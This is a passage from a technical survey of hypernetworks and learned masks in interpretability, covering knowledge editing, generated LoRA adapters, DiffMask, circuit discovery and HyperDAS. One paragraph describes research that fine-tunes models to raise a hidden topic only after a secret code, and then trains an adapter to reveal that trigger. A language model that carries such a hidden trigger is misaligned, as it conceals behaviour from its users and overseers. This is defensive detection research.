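|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) | 55% | 0% | 81% |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | 58% | 3% | 88% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 80% | 1% | 88% |
| T5-XXL (11 billion) | 87% | 4% | 89% |

MEND also damaged GPT-J less than fine-tuning did. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose by 0.031 after a MEND edit and by 0.125 after fine-tuning. KnowledgeEditor and MEND both had a 98% success rate on BART, a smaller model, so KnowledgeEditor's trouble was with larger models.

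Tests on randomly chosen unrelated inputs can miss mistakes on closely related ones. After MEND edited a model to answer "Who is the president of Mexico?" with "Andrés Manuel López Obrador", the model also named him as vice president. Simultaneous edits also interfere with one another. On BART, success fell from 98% for one edit to 89% for 25 edits and 67% for 125, although overall accuracy dropped by only 1.2 percentage points with 125 edits.

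Speed is the main advantage of a trained editor. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEND made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 98 seconds. ROME, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each fact, took 12.3 hours, or about 4.4 seconds per edit. Training MEND takes less than a day on one graphics card. If it took a full day, MEND would save time overall after about 20,000 edits. However, the results for 125 edits suggest that many of those 20,000 would fail if made at once.

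Recent editors use several other methods. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) still uses a hypernetwork, but to generate hidden states. Given an entity, the hypernetwork outputs a new hidden state that replaces the original at a chosen layer. For Llama2-7B, a version with one linear layer takes up 64 MB regardless of the number of edits, the size of one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at four bytes per number. *DOW-KE* (2026) optimises the weights directly. AlphaEdit (2025) and LOKI (2026), which it cites, allow only weight changes that don't affect a chosen set of other inputs. Much of the recent work on generating weights has moved from single facts to whole documents and tasks.

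### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

De Cao and colleagues suggested that their hypernetwork could also serve as a probe of the target model. Its changes to BART were concentrated in a few components, mostly in the bottom layer and in the matrices that compute attention queries and keys. These were not the components with the largest gradients. Because the hypernetwork was trained only to change facts, this pattern might suggest that BART stores its facts in those components, but De Cao and colleagues left a proper investigation to later work.

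Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption behind this conclusion in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They located facts with causal tracing, which resembles an interchange intervention except that the altered run uses the same prompt with random noise added to the subject's tokens. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which falls to 0.001 when noise obscures "The Space Needle". The researcher then copies hidden states from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. A layer's tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this copying restores.

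Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each with a false one, editing one of nine layers at a time. If edits work best where a fact is stored, they should succeed more often at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

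They then changed the task to resemble causal tracing more closely, for example by erasing a fact or making the model output the correct answer despite the noise. They also tried three other editing methods. Across all these combinations, the tracing effect explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance.

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. ROME succeeded on average in more than 96% of cases at every layer they tried except the last. On this view, causal tracing identifies where the model carries a fact, which may differ from where an edit can alter the output. They still consider causal tracing informative because it helped show that MLPs at the last token of a subject's name play a part in recalling facts.

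None of the editors they tested was a hypernetwork, and their experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. But the objection also applies to KnowledgeEditor, because successfully editing a fact by changing certain matrices is weak evidence that the fact is stored in them.

### From a description to an adapter

Hypernetworks that generate adapters from text date back at least to HYPTER, described in *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021). HYPTER takes a task description and generates small modules that sit between the layers of a language model. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) uses a hypernetwork to generate a LoRA adapter from a list of a dialect's grammatical features.

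Text-to-LoRA (2025) generates a LoRA from a written description of a task. For each chosen weight matrix W, the target model uses W + BA in place of W, where B and A are generated thin matrices. According to *LatentSkill* (2026), one multilayer perceptron generates all of these matrices. It runs separately for each target matrix, with an input that represents the task, the layer and the type of matrix.

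A task description mostly tells the model what kind of output to produce, but a document contains facts that the adapter has to store. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train for this with context distillation, in which a model without a document learns to imitate the same model with the document in its prompt. For a document c, a question x and an answer y, the loss is

L(φ) = KL( p(y | x, c; W) ‖ p(y | x; W + H(c; φ)) )

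The model that sees the document supplies the answers, so nobody has to write them.

The hypernetwork in Doc-to-LoRA first runs the document through the frozen target model and collects the hidden states at every layer. At each layer, eight learned query vectors attend to these states, however many tokens there are. Each of the eight results becomes one row of A and one column of B, which gives an adapter of rank 8. The hypernetwork splits a long document into chunks, generates a pair of matrices for each, and joins them side by side. The combined weight change is then the sum of the changes for the chunks:

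BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K

The rank grows with the length of the document, but the hypernetwork's output for each chunk stays the same size.

Charakorn and colleagues tested this by hiding a four-digit number in filler text. They trained a simplified version of Doc-to-LoRA on texts of 32 to 256 tokens, for a target model that can read about 8,000. The adapted model, which saw only the question, recalled the number almost perfectly for texts of up to 40,000 tokens. On SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages, the full version reached 82.5% of the score that the target model gets with the passage in its prompt. Generating an adapter took less than a second.

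*SHINE* identifies a weakness in earlier designs. Text-to-LoRA generates each piece of the adapter independently, and Doc-to-LoRA's output for a layer depends only on hidden states from below that layer. In ordinary training, by contrast, backpropagation makes the update to an early layer depend on the later ones.

SHINE adds 148 learned "memory" vectors to the end of the text and runs the target model over the whole sequence, using a separate trained adapter to help it process the text. It collects the memory vectors at every layer and passes them through a small transformer, which exchanges information between layers in both directions. It then splits and reshapes the output into the matrices A and B of the generated adapter. In the target model, Qwen3-8B, a rank-8 adapter for all the matrices of one layer has 606,208 entries, exactly as many as 148 vectors of 4,096 numbers. SHINE therefore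 doesn't need the large output layer that accounts for most of Text-to-LoRA's parameters.

The hypernetwork is trained in two stages, much like a language model. In the first stage, on 6 billion tokens, the target model has to reproduce a text from the generated adapter alone, or complete a text whose ending the hypernetwork did not see. The second stage uses questions and answers about passages. The table shows F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the correct one.

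| Test | No passage | SHINE adapter | Passage in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 22.0 | 63.6 | 86.8 |
| SQuAD, extended to about 2,000 tokens | 22.0 | 37.5 | 84.9 |
| MS MARCO (version 1) | 19.6 | 40.7 | 34.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.8 | 60.2 | 48.7 |

On SQuAD, the adapter loses about a third of the benefit of having the passage, and about three quarters when the passage is surrounded by irrelevant text. On the last two tests, the adapter scores higher than the prompt. SHINE's training included MS MARCO passages, so part of that advantage may come from learning what answers should look like. In a separate test with several questions per passage, SHINE took 0.3 seconds to generate an adapter and scored 55.6, while fine-tuning an adapter on each passage took 29.3 seconds and scored 33.0.

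A document may also contradict what the target model learned in training, as in knowledge editing. *SHINE* cites a 2026 analysis by Cheng, Shi and Li of how generated adapters fail when this happens.

Researchers have since applied the approach to code repositories and to skills for AI agents, as *vSFT* notes. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses no description and can generate a different adapter for every query.

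### The geometry of generated adapters

*LatentSkill* uses SHINE's architecture to turn an agent's written instructions, or "skills", into adapters. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the success rate was 74.3% with the adapters and 52.9% with the same instructions in the prompt. The paper also examines how the adapters for eight skills from the training data relate to one another. Five of these skills are for ALFWorld and three are for web search.

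The adapters formed two clusters. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.982 between skills of the same kind and 0.910 between skills of different kinds, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Coding, finance and writing skills, which were not among the eight, also clustered by subject.

Multiplying an adapter by a number adjusts its effect, but too large a number hurts performance. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, success rose from 43.6% without the adapter to 74.3% at 0.6 times its generated strength, then fell to 22.9% at 1.2 times. Adding adapters together can combine skills, but adding whole adapters may not help. With only the adapter for examining objects, the agent completed 21 of 31 examination tasks. Adding the whole adapter for picking up objects reduced this to 20, probably because instructions common to both skills counted twice. When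 the researchers split the skills into components and included the shared ones only once, the agent completed 25.

Eight skills is a small sample, and the clusters are small differences between adapters that are mostly alike. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) examined 20 adapters from the same hypernetwork and found an average similarity of 0.88. After they subtracted the average adapter, only 11.6% of the total squared size of the weights remained. The clusters may also come from the hypernetwork instead of the target model. A hypernetwork whose output varies smoothly with its input gives similar adapters for similar texts, whether or not the target model organises skills that way.

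### Small networks that people can read

The hypernetworks described so far modify an existing model. Liao, Liu and Tegmark, in *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks*, used one to generate all the weights of small networks, hoping to find algorithms that people could understand but had not thought of. Their hypernetwork has a setting, β, that controls the complexity of the networks it generates, and varying it produces solutions to the same problem that range from simple to complicated.

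The problem was to compute the L1 norm of a list of numbers, which is the sum of their absolute values:

‖x‖₁ = |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|

The obvious network uses ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons per input are enough, one for positive values and one for negative.

Liao and colleagues found three algorithms in the generated networks and named them double-sided, convexity and pudding. They had expected only the double-sided one. *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* ranks the convexity algorithm as the simplest and easiest to learn, followed by pudding and then double-sided. The convexity algorithm appears when the pressure towards simplicity is strongest, while the other two make different trade-offs between simplicity and error.

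The pudding algorithm surprised the researchers because it needs fewer hidden neurons than they had thought possible. Such a saving is possible because |x| = 2ReLU(x) − x. A network can use one neuron for each input and one more to subtract the sum of all the inputs, as long as a constant keeps that extra neuron's input positive. For ten inputs, this takes 11 neurons instead of 20.

A trained hypernetwork could also build working networks for input sizes not used in training, including larger ones. This suggests that it had learned a general method for building them rather than just memorising one set of weights. However, the demonstration is limited to a function with a one-line formula, and the method explains only the algorithms of networks that the hypernetwork itself generates, not those of networks that someone else has trained.

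### Reading a weight change

Some researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with a weight change and trying to find out what it does. Their tools output labels, scores or text rather than another network's parameters, so they are not hypernetworks.

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts the properties of a LoRA adapter from its weights, without running the model. An adapter is the product BA of two matrices, and many pairs of matrices give the same product. Doubling B and halving A, for example, leaves BA unchanged. W2T therefore converts every adapter to a standard form, a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size, then feeds these matrices to a transformer. For adapters of a model with 3 billion parameters, predicted scores on a test of school science questions correlated with measured scores at 0.99.

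Diff Interpretation Tuning instead trains a changed model to describe its own change. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. They then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of the copies, makes it name its topic. On 100 new topics, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 when the copies were asked directly. An adapter trained for this task was essentially useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned.

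Swadha and colleagues compared reading an adapter's weights with running the adapted model as ways to recover the original written skill. They used adapters from LatentSkill's hypernetwork and measured the share of the skill's key instructions that reappeared. A writer model given keywords and similar instruction lines, both looked up using the weights, recovered 22.3%. A second writer, also given a learned encoding of the whole adapter, recovered 22.7%, and 22.5% when the encoding came from a different skill's adapter, so the encoding added almost nothing. A writer trained on top of the running, adapted model recovered 39% to 44%, but no more than 1.5% with the wrong adapter. With other adapters, trained only to imitate the behaviour that a skill produces, trained writers recovered only 1% to 2% of the instructions.

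## Networks that predict which hidden states can be masked

DiffMask (Differentiable Masking) is an early case of a network trained to intervene on another network purely for interpretability. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to predict which input words or hidden states a language model does not need. DiffMask intervenes on those inputs and hidden states and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The paper calls the small network an interpreter or a probe, but it also counts as a hypernetwork because it outputs the parameters of an intervention.

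DiffMask builds on erasure, a method that treats a set of words as irrelevant if removing them leaves the model's output unchanged. An exact search has to compare every subset of words, and a 25-word sentence has about 34 million of them, so DiffMask instead predicts which words can be removed.

### From hidden states to a mask

To find out which input tokens are dispensable, DiffMask works as follows:

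1. The target model f reads the tokens x₁ to xₙ and outputs y. The run also produces hidden states at every layer.
2. At each layer up to a chosen layer ℓ, a classifier with one hidden layer reads the token's embedding and its hidden state. It outputs a vote, where 0 means "mask" and larger values mean "keep".
3. The product of a token's votes is its gate zᵢ, so a single vote of 0 masks the token.
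4. A learned baseline vector b takes the place of masked tokens: x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b.
5. The target model runs again on the masked input and outputs ŷ.

The baseline is learned because a vector of zeros might itself carry information for the target model.

A variant masks hidden states instead of inputs. The classifier for layer ℓ reads each hidden state at that layer and predicts its gate. The method then replaces the masked states with a baseline specific to the layer and reruns the remaining layers. This tests which positions at layer ℓ hold information that later layers need, whereas masking inputs tests whether the hidden states up to layer ℓ can be used to predict which words are dispensable.

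Training masks as much as possible while keeping the output nearly the same. With φ for the classifiers' weights, the problem is

minimise over φ and b: Σₓ (number of gates zᵢ that are not 0)

subject to D(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ m for every input x

D is the KL divergence between the original and new outputs. The margin m was 0.5 for sentiment classification and 1 for question answering. Since gradient descent cannot enforce the constraint directly, De Cao and colleagues solve a relaxed version:

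max over λ ≥ 0, min over φ and b: Σₓ [ (number of non-zero gates) + λ(D(y ‖ ŷ) − m) ]

The multiplier λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes changes to the output. It rises when the divergence exceeds m and falls when the divergence is below m.

### Making a yes-or-no choice differentiable

A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and so does a count of open gates. DiffMask therefore makes the gates random during training and draws them from the Hard Concrete distribution:

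s = σ( (log u − log(1 − u) + γ) / τ )

z = min(1, max(0, s(r − l) + l))

Here γ is the classifier's score for the token, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The temperature τ is 0.2, which pushes s towards 0 or 1. The second line stretches s from [0, 1] to [l, r], where l = −0.2 and r = 1, then sets negative values to exactly 0. For a score of γ = 0, a draw of u = 0.3 gives a gate of 0, u = 0.5 gives 0.4, and u = 0.7 gives 0.98.

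The randomness comes from u alone, so gradients can pass from the output through z to γ whenever the gate is not clipped. The probability that a gate is open also varies smoothly with the score:

P(z ≠ 0) = σ(γ − τ log(−l/r)) ≈ σ(γ + 0.32)

Training minimises the sum of these probabilities instead of the count. The classifiers' final bias starts at 5, so each vote is initially non-zero with a probability of about 99.5%. This was essential for training to converge. After training, the probability that a gate is open serves as the importance score. Only a gate of exactly 0 guarantees that no information gets through, since even a small non-zero value can leak some.

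De Cao and colleagues checked this relaxation against exact erasure on a small sentiment classifier, using sentences of up to 25 words and fitting gates to each sentence separately. The relaxation found an optimal mask for 33% of sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE, a standard method for training random discrete choices.

### The hindsight problem

A mask can preserve the output without reflecting how the model produced it. De Cao and colleagues show this with a model that reads up to ten digits and a query such as (8, 1), and answers whether the sequence contains more 8s than 1s. Its first layer combines each digit with the query, and its second layer reads the results in order. The model is more than 99% accurate, so it must count both digits. But when a sequence has more 8s, exact erasure keeps only one 8, because one 8 and no 1s still produce the answer "yes". The search starts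 from the known answer and finds the smallest input that reproduces it.

DiffMask cannot easily do this because it uses the same predictor for every sequence. After the first layer, two 8s in the same sequence have identical hidden states, so the predictor has to give them the same probability of being kept. Neither state contains the totals, so the predictor cannot determine whether the 8s outnumber the 1s. It therefore has to keep every 8 and every 1 to preserve the output across all sequences.

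When DiffMask's trained predictor received only the embeddings, which do not yet reflect the query, it gave every digit the same importance. After the first layer, it kept the digits in the query and dropped the rest. De Cao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to compare each method's importance scores for the hidden states with the correct ones. The divergence was 0.00 for DiffMask and between 0.18 and 0.27 for exact erasure and three other methods.

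The DiffMask paper also tests the method without amortisation on a sentiment model. Fitting the gates and the baseline to a single sentence led the method to mask every hidden state at every layer, apparently because a baseline tuned to one sentence can reproduce that sentence's output by itself. Removing the learned baseline as well produced masks with no meaningful pattern.

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) measures the effect of amortisation more precisely. Its method, GraphMask, predicts which edges a graph neural network can ignore. In the paper's toy task, the network has to judge whether a graph has more edges of one colour than of another, so the correct mask keeps all edges of those two colours.

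| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact erasure | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer, fitted to each example | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| GraphMask, one shared predictor | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The problem also appeared in a three-layer network for question answering. When masks were fitted to single examples, 91.0% of the edges they kept were in the top layer and 0.4% were in the bottom layer. But removing the bottom layer's edges reduced accuracy by 26%, while removing the top layer's reduced it by 7%. The shared predictor kept 27% of edges, mostly in the bottom layer, and accuracy fell by 0.4%.

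Schlichtkrull and colleagues credit two safeguards. The predictor uses the same weights for every example, and it reads only the states available at that point in the target's computation, never the final output. The second safeguard probably weakens in DiffMask's upper layers, where the hidden states already contain most of the answer.

A shared predictor can still encode the answer in its masks if it is trained together with the network that evaluates them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) examines L2X, which trains a selector and a classifier jointly. L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from one selected pixel per image, because the selector had recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. A jointly trained selector can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter, a problem that *Hide&Seek* (2026) studies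 further.

DiffMask's target model is frozen, so it cannot learn such a code. But Jethani and colleagues point out that masked inputs differ from a frozen model's training data, which makes its outputs on them less trustworthy. Amortised explanations can also be wrong for individual inputs. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) proposes detecting poor explanations and using them as initial guesses for a slower method.

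### What DiffMask found in BERT

De Cao and colleagues applied DiffMask to two versions of BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once. The first had 12 layers and classified the sentiment of film reviews. Its F1 score was 37.9% without masking, 38.3% with 46.3% of its input tokens masked, and 38.9% with 67.6% of its hidden states masked. The importance scores varied little across five training runs.

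The model could do without determiners, pronouns and punctuation, but needed adjectives and nouns. Strongly positive and negative words stayed unmasked for more layers than neutral ones. The special markers that BERT adds at the start and end of a sentence were not needed as inputs, but their hidden states were the most important. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT can infer missing markers and uses their positions to collect information from the rest of the sentence.

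The second model had 24 layers and answered questions about short passages. One question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. According to the passage, they practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. Exact erasure kept little besides the answer, discarding even the question. DiffMask kept the question, the word "practice" and the names of possible answers, and dropped "Santa Clara Marriott" only after 13 to 16 layers.

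Across the validation set, DiffMask dropped conjunctions and prepositions almost immediately, but usually kept proper nouns until after layer 14 and punctuation until after layer 17. Even with more than 95% of tokens masked in the higher layers, the model gave its original answer more than 90% of the time. When that answer was wrong, DiffMask still kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time, which may mean the model was still treating them as a candidate.

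The layer at which a token is dropped shows only where a small trained classifier can detect that the token is dispensable. That information may have been present in earlier layers in a form the classifier could not decode, and the target model may never use it to ignore the token.

### Masks fitted to one task

Later work kept the differentiable gates but often dropped the predictor, fitting one mask directly to all the examples of a task. This avoids much of the hindsight problem because the mask must work for many inputs. However, each new task requires a new mask.

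De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, also reversed the goal. Instead of preserving the output, they looked for the fewest neurons whose replacement would change it, for example from a singular verb to a plural one. The altered hidden state is

ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

where the mask m selects neurons and b contains learned replacement values. A penalty discourages changes to other predictions. In a recurrent language model with 1,300 hidden units, replacing five of them at the subject of the sentence flipped the verb's number in 88.8% of cases. Replacing 5.7 units on average flipped a gendered pronoun in 95.8% of cases. When the researchers intervened at every word, the method also found two units that earlier work had identified by testing neurons individually.

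*Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) introduced desiderata-based masking to locate model components. The researcher lists the effects that an intervention should have, and training finds a small set of components that produces them. Mueller and colleagues use this method to select neurons or sparse autoencoder features that carry a concept. A mask can only choose among the directions it is given, whereas DAS can learn new ones. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for two models, and DAS scored higher than masks over neurons in all eight comparisons. For the continent of a city in Gemma-2, DAS scored 84.2 and the neuron masks scored 69.7. Masks did much better with features from Shafran and colleagues' own method, which divides hidden states into regions, and scored 85.7 on the same task.

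Masks can also select connections. A circuit is a small part of a model's network of components that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and its edges carry one component's output to another's input. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) learn a gate zⱼᵢ for every edge from component j to component i. The input to component i becomes

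Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢyⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)ỹⱼ ]

where yⱼ is component j's output on the original prompt and ỹⱼ its output on a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. A closed gate therefore performs an interchange intervention on one edge, with no need for a learned baseline.

One test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". On a varied set of these, Edge Pruning found a circuit in GPT-2 Small with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's circuit, at the same faithfulness. It also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges. On a logic task, circuits with less than 0.04% of those edges matched the full model.

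Gradient-based scores sometimes outperform learned masks. In the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, the best method on average was EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients. Their mask-based method was competitive but needed too much memory for the larger models. In contrast, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that learned masks found much smaller circuits than gradient-based scores did, in models trained to have few non-zero weights. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a team that combined the two approaches by starting Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores, which sped up convergence. Researchers have also learned masks at several scales, from whole blocks to single neurons, in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), and over both weights and edges of speech models in *Sparse Weight and Edge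 Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026).

Fitting one circuit to a whole task assumes that the model handles every example in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this assumption with gradient-based methods in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, which shows that a faithful circuit can combine two separate mechanisms.

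The same can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant in only 43 pairs. DiffMask at least allows for such variation, because its shared predictor produces a different mask for each example.

### An agent that learns to find circuits

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes circuit discovery as "automated, but not amortised", because each method starts again for every behaviour. It trains a single policy, a network that chooses actions, to find circuits for many behaviours in GPT-2 Small. The policy learns by reinforcement learning, whereas DiffMask sends gradients through the target model.

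The model has about 32,000 edges, too many for the policy to handle, so EAP-IG first selects the 3,000 with the highest scores. The policy then removes edges step by step. It can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at once, cut all remaining edges from one component, or stop. After each cut, the target model runs with the removed edges set to their values from an altered prompt, which gives the circuit's faithfulness:

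f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL is the divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit, and KL_cut is its value with every edge removed. The reward for each step is the change in

Φ = w(1 − k/3000) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, and w and λ are fixed weights. The first term rewards small circuits. The second is a heavy penalty for letting faithfulness fall below a target τ, which is set slightly below what all 3,000 edges can achieve.

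The policy scores every edge with the same small network, using features such as the edge's EAP-IG score and the layers it connects, so it can also work on behaviours it was not trained on. Khadka trained it on 12 behaviours and tested it on seven others. The training behaviours were four variants each of three tasks: completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, choosing a later year, and completing code documentation.

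Without further training, the policy's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.997 for gendered pronouns but only 0.83 to 0.87 for two logic puzzles, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. Khadka then trained the policy for 80 more iterations on each new behaviour. The table compares the results with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and starts over for each behaviour.

| Unseen behaviour | Edges, no further training | Edges, further training | Faithfulness, further training | Edges, ACDC |
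|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 628 | 390 | 0.995 | 67 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 440 | 0.937 | 163 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 | 0.957 | 103 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 290 | 0.920 | 108 |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | 700 | 0.943 | 155 |
| Country–capital | 753 | 650 | 0.892 | 113 |
| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 | 0.933 | 217 |

ACDC's circuits were much smaller, with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 on every behaviour except country–capital, where it reached only 0.72.

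There is good evidence that what the policy learns in pretraining transfers to new behaviours. Policies trained from scratch on a new behaviour for 200 iterations produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger than the pretrained policy did after 80 iterations. The policy also does more than reproduce the EAP-IG ranking. On nine of the ten behaviours Khadka compared, its circuit was at least as faithful as one made of the same number of top-ranked edges.

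For the six unseen behaviours with components named in earlier research, the circuits included 42 of the 44 named components. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because GPT-2 Small has only 156 attention heads and MLPs, and a circuit with hundreds of edges can include many of them.

The savings in computation are doubtful. Training took about 600,000 runs of the target model, and applying the policy to a new behaviour takes about 2,500. ACDC averaged about 6,600 runs on the seven unseen behaviours. By the break-even formula for amortised optimisation, the policy would start to save computation after about 145 behaviours, and only for a user willing to accept larger circuits. The further training adds about 40,000 runs per behaviour, which is more than ACDC needs, so with that step the policy never saves computation. Khadka claims no saving in total compute and presents the result as evidence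 that circuit discovery can be learned.

Selecting edges in advance also limits what the policy can find. Khadka excluded induction, the copying of a pattern from earlier in the text, because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate edges. All the experiments use GPT-2 Small, and larger models have far more edges. The policy also needs pairs of original and altered prompts for each new behaviour, whereas HyperDAS selects token positions using a written description of the concept.

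## HyperDAS: from a concept description to token positions

HyperDAS takes three texts as input: a description of a concept, a base prompt and a counterfactual prompt. In an example from Sun and colleagues, these are "The country of a city", "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". HyperDAS also uses the hidden states that the target model, Llama3-8B, produces when run on each prompt.

The first stage of HyperDAS pairs the base tokens that should get new values with the counterfactual tokens that should supply them. In the example, it pairs "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", with "Paris". The second stage builds a subspace for the concept and replaces the base token's values in that subspace with those of the counterfactual token. Llama3-8B then completes "Vienna is in" with "France".

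Researchers usually choose the token positions themselves. For example, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, applied DAS and several other methods to Qwen3 models. They intervened at the prompt's subject token and took its position from the prompt template.

### Encoding the concept

The hypernetwork is a transformer with eight blocks. It uses the target model's embedding table, which assigns each token its first vector, to convert a description of E tokens into E vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

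The blocks update these vectors by attention. Each position computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position it can draw on. It then adds up the value vectors of those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values come from the same sequence, while in cross-attention the keys and values come from a different sequence than the queries.

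Block p of HyperDAS uses both kinds:

e′ = self-attention within eₚ

e″ = cross-attention from e′ to the base run

eₚ₊₁ = cross-attention from e″ to the counterfactual run

Here eₚ stands for the description's vectors as they enter the block. The formulas leave out each block's multilayer perceptron. The queries always come from the description, while the keys and values in the second and third lines come from the target model's hidden states.

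Every block can use hidden states from all of the target model's layers. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so a ten-token prompt supplies 320 hidden states. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this design to generate steering vectors. It uses only the hidden states from the layer where it intervenes, and it intervenes at every token position, so it doesn't have to select positions.

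After the eighth block, HyperDAS keeps only the vector at the last token of the description as the concept encoding, e. The last token is the natural choice because, with causal attention, it is the only one that can draw on the whole description.

Cross-attention makes the encoding depend on the prompts as well as the description. For example, "the country of a city" is encoded differently when the prompts mention Vienna and Paris than when they mention other cities. HyperDAS can therefore select different positions for the same concept in different sentences.

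Sun and colleagues tested how much each part of the encoder matters. Their results, shown in the table, match the scores they report for RAVEL's cities.

| Version | Disentangle | Cause | Iso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HyperDAS | 82.4 | 70.8 | 93.9 |
| Without cross-attention | 76.1 | 68.2 | 83.9 |
| Stored vectors instead of the transformer | 31.0 | 15.1 | 46.9 |

Removing cross-attention to the hidden states lowered Iso by 10 points and Cause by less than 3. Access to these states therefore seems to help mainly with keeping other attributes unchanged.

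The last row is harder to explain. Its Disentangle score is well below the 50 or so that an intervention with no effect would get. Yet without cross-attention, the encoding depends only on the description, and there are only six city attributes. If each attribute has one description, six stored vectors could exactly match the transformer's encodings. So the large gap between the second and third rows probably means that the stored vectors were harder to train.

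### Hiding the question

Access to the base run also allows a shortcut. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with the base prompt "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of" and the instruction "Localize the latitude of the city". A correct intervention replaces Vienna's latitude with Paris's and leaves the country unchanged, so the model should still answer "Austria".

The hidden states at "country" reveal which attribute the prompt asks about. During training, HyperDAS learned to use this to skip the intervention whenever the prompt and the description concerned different attributes. Skipping it leaves the answer unchanged, which is correct in all such cases. HyperDAS could therefore get a high Iso score without learning to separate latitude from country.

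To prevent this, Sun and colleagues mask the hidden states of the attribute mention and every token after it, so HyperDAS can't attend to or select them. The hidden states of earlier tokens carry no information from the word "country", because tokens in Llama3-8B can't attend to later ones.

The earlier wording can still give hints. For example, "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the" is more likely to be followed by a country than by a latitude. Such hints may account for some of the 10 points that cross-attention adds to Iso.

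The mask also excludes the end of the prompt from the search. In the price task that Wu and colleagues studied, the result of the comparison appeared at the final token in later layers. HyperDAS could not select the final token in a prompt like the one about Vienna, where the attribute comes just before the end.

### Scoring every pair of tokens

HyperDAS compares the concept encoding with every possible pair of one base token and one counterfactual token. It uses only the hidden states from layer l, the layer where the intervention will take place. Let h_b be the hidden state at base token b and ĥ_c the one at counterfactual token c. A linear layer F converts the two, which have 8,192 entries together, into a single vector of 4,096:

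g(b, c) = F([h_b ; ĥ_c])

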